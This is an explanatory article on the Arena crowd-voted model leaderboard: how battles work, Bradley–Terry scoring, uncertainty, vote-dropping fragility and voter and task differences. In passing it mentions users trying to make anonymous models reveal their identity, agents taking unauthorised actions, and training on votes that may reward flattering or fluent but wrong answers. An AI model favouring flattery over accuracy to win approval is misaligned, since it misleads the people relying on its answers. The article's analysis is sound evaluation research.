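# Crowdsourced pairwise arena leaderboards as a proxy for human preference

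## What a crowd-voted leaderboard is and what it is taken to show

A crowd-voted leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes by visitors to a website. Each visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. A statistical procedure turns these votes into a score for each model, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became LMArena in 2025 and Arena in January 2026.

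Many of the models on the site are language models, which are computer programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Their developers then train them further to give useful answers to requests, not just likely continuations. A request is called a prompt, and it can be a question, an instruction, or sometimes a whole pasted document. Two models will usually answer the same prompt differently.

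In Arena, a preference is one person's choice between two answers to one prompt at one moment. In ordinary speech, the word can also mean a settled liking or a considered judgement about what is good. Much of the argument over Arena is about how far the momentary choice can stand in for the settled judgement.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a user asks for a polite note declining a wedding invitation. The site shows two responses, from models it has picked but does not name. The left one might be three warm sentences, and the right one several versions under headings. The user then votes. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the names of both models appear only after the vote.

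*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes four possible votes: one for each model, a tie, and "both are bad". An undecided user can also keep sending prompts to the same two models before voting. Long exchanges were rare in the early data, with conversations up to January 2024 averaging 1.3 turns (a turn is one prompt with its answers). After each vote the site draws new models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

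The names stay hidden because voters may favor a famous brand. The official rankings therefore count only votes cast before the voter knew which models they were judging, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also has a side-by-side mode, where users pick two models by name, and a direct mode for chatting with a single model. Side-by-side votes go into research data but do not affect the rankings. A model's replies can reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its maker's, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove such conversations.

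Since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboard since 12 May. The battles begin in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The company now corrects for both when it computes scores for text and several other categories.

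Nobody tells voters what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that so many different people could never apply one grading standard consistently, and that asking each for a comparison was simpler. They also left the prompt box empty to encourage variety. Voters therefore write their own questions and choose their own criteria, which might be accuracy, brevity, warmth or humor, and the vote doesn't record why they preferred an answer.

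Most battles seem to end without a vote. By April 2025, Arena had counted more than 3 million votes but had shown users tens of millions of pairings. In a June 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena told users there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. The people behind the rankings have therefore selected themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by choosing to vote.

### Why fixed tests fell short

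Before 2023, people usually compared language models with benchmarks, which are standard tests. A benchmark is most often a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a program that marks the answers. MMLU, a widely used example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but Chiang and colleagues listed problems with them.

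One problem with benchmarks was that their questions leaked into training data. Developers gather training text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate, often with their answers. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory. Prompts that users have just written are harder to prepare for. In 2025 LMArena estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh, which leaves around 30% that were not.

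The other problem was that most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can't grade a note declining a wedding invitation by comparing it with the correct one. In *Chatbot Arena*, the blog post that launched the platform, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) gave this as their main reason for turning to human comparison. Earlier, when they released their own chat model, Vicuna, they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade its answers. That worked for a single release, but it gave them no rating system that could grow as new models arrived every week.

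Chiang and colleagues sorted existing tests by whether their questions were fixed or fresh, and whether responses were scored against known answers or by preference. MMLU has fixed questions and known answers, while weekly programming contests have fresh questions and known answers. Two tests from 2023, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, gave models fixed prompts and used GPT-4 to approximate human preference. Chiang and colleagues placed Chatbot Arena in the remaining category, which combines fresh prompts with the preferences of live people.

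Zheng and colleagues wanted a ranking system that could handle many models without enough battles between every possible pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and show which of any two models ranked higher or whether they were tied. They borrowed a rating system from chess that does roughly this, and the platform later moved to a closely related statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model. Requiring a single order assumes that there is one to find, even though different voters may want different things.

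### From a Berkeley project to a company

The first leaderboard, dated 3 May 2023, ranked nine models using 4,700 votes collected over about a week. Vicuna came first with a score of 1169, and the last model scored 858. By January 2024, the platform had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from about 90,000 users.

LMSYS, the research collective that built Vicuna, also developed Chatbot Arena. It moved the project to a separate website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., to run the site under the name LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company raised $100 million the following month. On 6 January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million, at a valuation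 of $1.7 billion, and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It changed its name to Arena on 28 January.

By the end of June 2026 the company had reached more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Its co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, gave these figures when announcing how fast its income from paid evaluations had grown (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*).

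Arena now publishes separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images and video, and their rankings can disagree. In the last full week of November 2026, Google's models held the first three places on the overall chat board, while Anthropic's held the first three for web development. The top scores on the chat board were close, with first place at 1527 and tenth at 1501. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings on a Chinese technology news site, warns that the scores reflect users' subjective preference and do not test absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error should be treated as ties.

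Some leaderboards do not rely on votes alone. Since June 2026, a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, has used users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file the agent made or ask it to try again. An "Alignment Index", which followed in October, tracks failures in agents' work, including actions the user never authorised.

### Who relies on the rankings

Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading AI companies already widely cited the leaderboard, and a high rank is useful in a launch announcement. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers also check the rankings before they release a model or make a product decision. According to the same article, corporate buyers have to choose between models when vendors' claims are unreliable and in-house testing is slow and expensive. A neutral ranking appeals to them. The press often treats the leaderboard as the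 industry's league table. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* advised anyone who wanted to know which models were up and which were down to "look no further".

Developers can also use votes to train models. From people's choices between pairs of answers, a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them, in the words of its *How It Works*, "build better models for people like you". One vote can therefore help to score a current model and to train its successor. If voters favor a quality that does them no good, that quality will raise a model's rank, and training may reproduce it in later models.

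### Four meanings of "proxy"

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot easily measure what they care about. People who cite Arena care about different things, and they use its votes to support at least four different claims. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one does not automatically support the next.

The most modest claim, and the easiest to check, is that a model's score predicts how Arena's users will vote. The check compares how often one model should beat another, according to their scores, with how often it did. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on their first 4,700 votes and found that the ratings predicted win rates relatively well. Even a perfect match would not show that the scores reflect the preferences of people who don't use the site.

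Saying that the scores predict what the wider public would choose is a bigger step. LMArena took it in 2025, when it described the leaderboard as designed to show which models "people genuinely prefer". Angelopoulos has gone further and likened Arena to a democracy, in which voting "allows us to represent people". The comparison is a bit generous, because an election has a register of voters and gives each of them one ballot, whereas Arena invites anyone who visits to vote as often as they like. Arena tells users in its FAQ that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable and more representative. More votes do make it more reliable, because random noise shrinks as they accumulate, but extra votes from the same sort of people don't make it more representative.

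Suppose AI enthusiasts prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If enthusiasts cast 70% of the votes on the site, A wins 55.5% of its battles against B there. But if enthusiasts make up 10% of the public, A would win only 46.5% of the time among the public, which would put B ahead. More votes in the same proportions would make the site's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the public's preference. To find out whether anything like this happens, someone has to give the same comparisons to people recruited to resemble the public.

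Another claim is that the rankings show which model helps people more. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena spoke of measuring "the real utility of AI". This is quite plausible for the wedding note, since the sender is probably the best judge of it. It is much less plausible for someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, because they don't know the answer and may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A perfectly representative sample of the public might do the same. LMArena would reply that its voters include subject experts and that people judge with care when the prompt is their own. That may be true, but it needs checking against the facts or against what users later manage to do with the answers.

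The most ambitious claim is about values, the standards by which people judge what is right as well as what is useful. Angelopoulos told Arena's users in June 2026 that by voting they were "guiding AI towards your values". A person can enjoy a flattering answer, vote for it, and still believe that an assistant ought not to flatter. A request for a recipe or a few lines of code seldom involves anyone's values. When a prompt does involve values, as with abortion or how far to respect someone's wish to take a risk, voters disagree, and a single average score can hide that disagreement. Supporting this claim would require comparisons on contested questions and an independent record of what the voters believe.

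## How votes become scores and ranks

All four of those claims rest on one number per model, the Arena score. Arena gets it by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. The model gives every competitor a single strength. Write a for the strength of model A and b for the strength of model B. The probability that A wins a battle between them is then

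P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of wins to losses: each extra unit of strength multiplies A's odds by e.

Arena estimates the models' strengths from the votes because it can't observe them directly. Any set of strengths implies a probability for each vote, and Arena chooses the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model, holding a 1 for the model on one side, a −1 for its opponent and zeros everywhere else. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues write the same criterion as a penalty to minimize. Upsets affect the fit strongly because they add more to this penalty. A vote adds about 0.1 if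 the strengths gave the actual winner a 90% chance, and 2.3 if they gave it only 10%.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A has never been compared with C. The fit puts the odds at 1.5 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning. This chaining lets Arena rank hundreds of models on one list even though many pairs have rarely or never been compared. It is also a strong assumption, because the odds in real votes may not multiply this way.

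Arena excludes some votes from the regression. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it keeps on its most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also uses a language model to detect users who are trying to make a model reveal its identity, and this filter flags a further few per cent.

### What a gap of points means

Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so only the gaps between models carry information. Arena is free to choose the scale, and it chose one that looks like a chess rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

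P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and call it "purely cosmetic". (Their recipe gives ten-to-one odds if strengths are in powers of ten. A strength in powers of e, as in the first formula, needs dividing by 2.303 beforehand.)

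| Lead in points | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 29 | 1.18 to 1 | 54.2% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The two smallest gaps in the table come from the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was twelfth with 1498. Someone who judged twenty battles between the first and twelfth models could expect to prefer the leader in about eleven. The gap between first and twelfth was smaller in early September, when ITHome listed scores of 1507 and 1489. That 18-point difference gives the leader a 52.6% chance of winning.

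The Bradley–Terry model has only wins and losses, but Arena's users often declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The predicted percentage is therefore a model's wins plus half its ties, as a share of all its votes, which is not quite its share of the votes that picked a winner.

Two Arena tables from mid-November 2026, one with ties and one without, show the difference. The leading model had 4,273 votes in the first and 3,309 in the second, and most of its rivals also lost about a quarter of their votes. Leaving out ties widened the gap between first and twelfth place from 32 points to 41 but hardly changed the order. If a quarter of the battles between Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Spark 1.3 end in ties, the leader's 54.2% corresponds to about 55.6% of the decisive votes.

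Arena now combines votes that include ties with votes from converted direct chats, which contain no ties because Arena discards the battles that users skip.

### Why Arena dropped the Elo update

The scores still look like chess ratings because the platform began with the chess rating system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The platform now uses the same win formula but calculates the scores differently. In the Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating.

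Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models both start at 1500, with K set to 32. A wins the first game and rises to 1516, while B drops to 1484. B wins the second, a mild upset, so A loses 17.5 points and ends at 1498.5, with B at 1501.5. Each has won once, but B is about three points ahead because its win came later. Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, because their skill changes and last month's games are better evidence of it than games from five years ago.

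When Chiang, Li and colleagues announced the switch in December 2023, they pointed out that a language model with a fixed version number should not change in this way. They also had the complete history of battles, whereas the chess rule suits a federation whose players compete all over the world and need their ratings updated as they go. Their Elo ratings had been unstable with a large K and slow to rise for new models with a small K. As a stopgap, they shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results, which steadied the scores but made the margins of error too wide. The Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all votes at once and ignores their order, gave almost the same ranking with better margins of error.

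Giving a model one score based on all its votes assumes that the model doesn't change, but companies can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. The platform had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When Chiang, Li and colleagues scored the versions separately, the March version got 1201 and the June version 1152. At first they could not say whether users preferred the March version or whether the voters and the competition had changed after its retirement. They put it back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

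### Evening out the match-ups

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. In early data from Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Google's Gemini Pro met the smallest Llama 2 model in 30. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true, this imbalance would affect only the precision of the scores. But the formula is an approximation, and a model may do better against some opponents than its overall strength implies. In that case, an unweighted fit would make the model's score depend mainly on its results against its most frequent opponents.

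The remedy is to divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. Each of those 30 battles then counts for roughly a hundred times as much as one of the 3,053, and the scores come out as if every pair had met equally often. In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting, meant to treat new models and retired ones more fairly. The weighting makes the scores noisier, because when 30 votes carry the weight of 3,000, a few odd votes affect the result a great deal. Arena warned that the margins of error would widen and more models would tie.

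Part of the unevenness was deliberate. The 2024 paper proposed an adaptive rule that shows each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so an extra vote reduces it most for pairs with few votes. If two pairs had equally variable results, the one with 100 votes would be shown about 31 times as often as the one with 1,000.

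Chiang, Zheng and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on simulated votes, using strengths they had estimated from 213,576 real votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to measure the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. For the scores, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200. They called the improvement substantial, which is fair for the win rates, but the saving of about 5% on the scores is modest for a leaderboard.

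The regression can also include columns for factors other than model identity. For its converted direct chats, Arena adds one column for the left-hand bias and another for the same-maker advantage. The fit then estimates the size of both effects, which keeps them out of the models' scores. Arena adjusts for length and formatting in the same way.

Outsiders can run these calculations themselves with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's free software package, which contains the code behind the public boards, including the weighting and the extra columns. A few lines of code are enough to download a set of votes that the company released in July 2025 and print a ranking. Outsiders can't recompute today's board from the full record, however, because the company publishes only a portion of its votes, as it acknowledges in its FAQ.

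### How sure a score is

A different batch of votes from the same crowd would give slightly different scores, and the confidence interval beside each score shows how much it is likely to vary. Arena long computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the old one, refitting the scores, and repeating many times to see how much they change. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues compared this with a direct formula called the "sandwich" estimate. They preferred the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples, and in simulations with up to 20 models the intervals contained the true strength about as often as they should. The public leaderboard still used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025, when Arena switched to a closed formula that gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

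The sandwich estimate remains valid even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but the intervals it gives are then around the best single-score summary of how Arena's visitors vote. They account for random variation in which visitors are sampled, but not for how those visitors differ from other people.

In Arena's mid-November table, the leader had 1526 points from 4,273 votes, with a margin of error of 10 points either way. The margin was 5 points for the runner-up, which had 20,779 votes, and 3 points for a model in sixth place, which had 84,375. Halving a margin takes about four times as many votes. The models in seventh and eighth place were one point apart, and each would need between one and two million votes to establish that difference. The whole text board has 9.2 million votes for 427 models.

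Comparing the September scores with those from 22 November gives a rough check on the intervals. Eight of the ten leading models in ITHome's table were still in the top fifteen on 22 November. Their scores had all moved by six points or less and were still within their September intervals. This stability is mostly unsurprising because the later scores include the earlier votes, but it is more impressive for the three models that had only about 3,000 to 5,000 votes in September. Ranks were less stable than scores. Claude Fable 5 lost just three points but fell from first place to sixth, largely because stronger models were added.

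### From scores to ranks

A ranked list puts one model first even when the scores are too uncertain to show which is best. LMArena now reports both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is a model's position when the models are sorted by score. The rank spread is the range of positions consistent with the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

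The leader in mid-November had an interval from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above that, so the leader's best rank was 1. Two other models had intervals that reached above 1516, so its worst rank was 3. One was a Google model with a score of 1522, and the other was a Meta model with a score of 1511 and an interval that ended at 1517. All three models had rank spreads that included first place. The spreads get much wider further down the board. A Moonshot model in 24th place, with just under 4,000 votes, had a spread from 9 to 50.

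Before this change, the board displayed only the best rank. That Moonshot model would have appeared in ninth place, largely because so few people had voted on it. LMArena admitted that the old method favored models with wide intervals, which are mostly new ones. This was a problem because new models are also the ones their makers are busy advertising.

The rank spread is cautious, sometimes too cautious. A model's worst rank is calculated as if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and every rival's were at the top, which is very unlikely. For example, the leader was 15 points ahead of the Meta model. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so a direct comparison would distinguish the two models even though their intervals overlap.

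LMArena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. The fourth-place model had a spread of 3 to 10 and the leader had a spread of 1 to 3, so they were tied by this definition because both spreads included rank 3. But the top of the fourth-place model's interval was 1513, three points below the bottom of the leader's.

When a leaderboard shows many intervals together, some are likely to miss the true value by chance. Arena-Rank's example computes 95% intervals one model at a time, so on a board of 427 models about 21 would miss. The 2024 paper ranked models using wider intervals, designed to hold for all models at once. Even so, it could place GPT-4 Turbo first and an early GPT-4 second without any overlap, while Zephyr 7B, listed last, could have been anywhere from 19th to 37th.

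### Removing two votes

Confidence intervals describe what would happen if Arena collected its votes again. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many existing votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Testing every pair of votes in their main dataset of 57,477 would mean refitting the ranking model 1.65 billion times, and testing larger groups is infeasible. Instead, they estimated how much every vote in the dataset contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, deleted the few that did most to preserve their order, and refitted the ranking model exactly. The estimate can miss a fragile ranking, but the refit confirmed every reversal they report. The method takes under three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

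Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, reversed the order of the two leading models, putting GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same OpenAI model. Removing three could change which models made the top five. In both of the decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Upsets like these have the largest effect on the fitted scores. When Huang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, review the two votes, it judged that a typical user would have chosen differently.

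Other boards from the same platform were only slightly harder to overturn. It took removing 28 of 29,845 votes for questions about images, 18 of 10,501 for web development and 61 of 24,469 for search. Huang and colleagues also tested the ranks that Arena derives from confidence intervals, and found boards where a model no longer held first place alone after they deleted a small number of votes.

The result is less serious than it sounds, since the two votes out of 57,477 were picked to do the most damage, not removed at random, and a near-tie is easy to tip. Professional basketball rankings are nearly as fragile under the same test, since deleting 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. Huang and colleagues interpret the fragility as a sign of weak signal in the votes, and suggest that arenas ask voters how confident they are so that the fit can give hesitant votes less weight. That might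 help, but two versions of the same model may be about equally good.

Huang and colleagues found that one set of AI comparisons, MT-Bench, was much harder to disturb. It has 80 carefully written questions, and changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that its expert judges and choice of questions explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the version judged by a language model was also fairly robust, at 1.7%. MT-Bench also compared only six models. Huang and colleagues found that fragility depends on the size of the gap between models, which suggests that a clear gap at the top would also make the ranking harder to disturb.

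The percentage is also tiny partly because it is a share of all votes on the board, most of which concern other models. In mid-November 2026, the text board's leader had 4,273 votes and was four points ahead. If all votes had equal weight, deleting about fifty of its wins would have erased that lead. Those fifty votes are roughly one in 85 of the leader's votes, but only about one in 180,000 of all votes on the board.

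## What a single score for all voters leaves out

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each model one strength, no matter how many votes Arena collects, who is voting, or what they asked. That strength is also the same whether the opponent is a closely related model or one from another company.

### Similar models

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer, a rule now known as Luce's axiom. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus stay at even odds, and since the two buses are equally attractive, the car and each bus should get a third of the trips. More plausibly, the car keeps about half and the buses split the rest.

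The axiom also implies that Arena can predict A against C from the results of A against B and B against C. This prediction also fails for near-copies. Suppose the blue bus is slightly cheaper than the red one. Each bus wins about half the time against the car, so the two get almost equal strengths and the formula predicts a nearly even split between them. But the buses differ only in fare, so nearly everyone choosing between them takes the cheaper one.

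Language models come in families of near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or several sizes of the same generation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for the bus problem in 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. For each kind of related pair, they then estimated how much more lopsided the votes were than the scores implied, compared with unrelated pairs.

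When voters compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the formula predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). This turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for two sizes of the same model and 1.12 for other pairs of models from the same lab. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

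Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the answers were in two batches of votes that Arena had released with the text of the answers. They compared wording, meaning, length and style, measuring style by counting features such as headings, bullet points and emoji. In the 2025 batch, votes became 1.12 times as decisive for each standard deviation of extra similarity in wording, and the family labels added almost no predictive power once this similarity was accounted for. In the 2024 batch, similarity of style was the best predictor, and the labels still helped. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both batches. Voters may notice the remaining differences more easily when two answers look alike.

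Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. If half of them love the chatty tone a lab gives its models and half dislike it, the tone pulls battles with other labs' models towards an even split. The tone cancels out when two of that lab's models face each other. Arena's votes are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the first.

The effect on the leaderboard is small. On votes Bakshi and colleagues held out of the fit, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. Correcting for family moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. A correction based on similarity moved some models in the 2025 batch by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers. That is more serious, because 26 points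 separate first place from tenth.

A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore look at direct votes between them. In the team's simulations, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate to within 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce the error further. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

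Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the chaining but not what happens when a third option appears. Bakshi and colleagues studied this by having four language models, rather than human voters, judge menus of two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the other two instead of an unrelated answer, the odds of a judge choosing the dissimilar answer over the original rose by about 10%, as the bus example would suggest. But when they compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to about 3% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although two of the four judges still showed it clearly. Part of the effect may come from similar answers doing well on the same prompts.

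### Differences that voters miss

A vote can also mislead because the voter missed something. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs of answers that are close in quality from pairs whose difference is hidden, as when a fluent reply contains a subtle error. Votes can split evenly on both kinds of pair, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as near-ties.

A single score can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better model in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three models and C the worst. A beats B 51% of the time. B beats C 75% of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B's answers, but A beats C only 55% of the time because those faults are easier to miss beside A's. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores put B first, since B wins 62% of its battles and A wins 53%. Xing constructs a case of this kind, and collecting more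 votes would not correct the ranking.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in the 57,477 real battles from which Huang and colleagues had deleted their two decisive votes. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If one score per model were enough, the log-odds around any loop (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. Inconsistencies around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would account for 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

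So no set of single scores fits these votes exactly, but the best set comes close, losing 0.0034 bits per comparison (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win, as they do on Arena (p = 0.06). Xing accepts that pooling different voters and prompts could create the loops even if every voter were fully attentive. Bakshi and colleagues add that limited attention should make pairs that are hard to tell apart look less decisive, whereas near-copies look more decisive. This is evidence against limited attention as the explanation for near-copies, unless their one difference is easy to spot because everything else matches.

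### Individual voters

A 60% win rate for model A over model B could mean that every voter leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of voters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, ten groups of equal size each have their own ranking. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the leaderboard is also the same, with a, b and c on top. Everyone in the second population has their favorite model among those three, but 40% of people in the first like those three the least.

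Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how far real voters differ. They computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 people with at least 25 votes in an early Arena release, which covered 13,383 users and 20 models. They compared each ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. Under Bradley–Terry, 57% of these users had correlations below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

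That conclusion rests on few votes per person. These users asked an average of 59 different questions each, or about six battles per model. Even against opponents of known strength, six battles determine a score only to within about 280 points either way, and the nine models on Arena's first leaderboard spanned 311 points. Someone who agreed completely with the crowd could easily end up with a quite different ranking. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is another reason for doubt, since both figures come from the same people's votes. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual taste, but it may just be less accurate with so few votes.

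The users differed in what they asked and how they wrote. One asked mostly about history and government, while another asked about more than 20 topics. Some wrote formal, complete sentences, and others typed fragments without articles or punctuation. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program on 97 users to predict a person's ranking of the models from these traits, then tested it on the other 18. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, the program had 35% lower error for Elo rankings and 12% lower error for Bradley–Terry rankings. That suggests some real differences in taste, though the team chose the program's design by its results on the same 18 people, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The program also used all the traits at once, so the results don't show which models are preferred by users with a particular topic or style.

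Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that accounts for disagreement among users. Under their rule, the top k models should not leave out any model that more than 1/k of users prefer to all of them. In the population split 60 to 40, the top three break this rule because 40% of people prefer f to all three. The team also used Arena's votes to simulate users, with a cluster of tastes for each of 20 prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry top five broke the rule when users within a cluster largely agreed, while the alternative rankings satisfied it at every list length. Arena couldn't apply the method directly to its old votes, because the method requires control over which pairs each person compares.

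### Tasks

The evidence for differences between tasks is stronger than the evidence for differences between individual voters, because each category has far more votes than any one person casts. On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative writing ranking was based on 1.5 million votes and its software and IT services ranking on 3.1 million. The two rankings had different models in first place.

| Model | Rank in creative writing | Rank in software and IT |
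|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | outside the top 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 132 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 71 | 135 |

Nine models appear in the top fifteen of both lists, so the two lists are clearly related. The gaps in points are also modest. Muse Wonder trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 37 points in creative writing, which gives Claude Fable 5.2 about a 55% chance of winning a battle between them.

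Rankings change more when votes are sorted into finer categories. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from 2025 into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. That record is hard to attribute to chance, though chance alone would produce a few odd rankings among 53 categories.

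An overall ranking weights each task by how often Arena's visitors submit it. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers set the weights. A reader picks categories from a tree, drops the irrelevant ones, and gives more weight to those that matter. The ranking updates immediately. The reader can also open sample prompts to check that a category matches their work. Someone building a tutor for teenagers could remove software development and give extra weight to clear explanations. Ten people with experience of AI models tried the tool in interviews, which show how people might use it but not whether it helps them choose better models.

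Narrower categories have fewer votes. The tool's finest level has 400 groups of prompts with about 340 votes each, which leaves each of the 53 models with around 13 battles per group. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) estimates a separate strength for each model in each category, but assumes that a few shared patterns explain most of the differences. Votes from other categories can then improve the estimates for a category with few votes. Another method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, produces a ranking for each prompt.

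### When an average is enough

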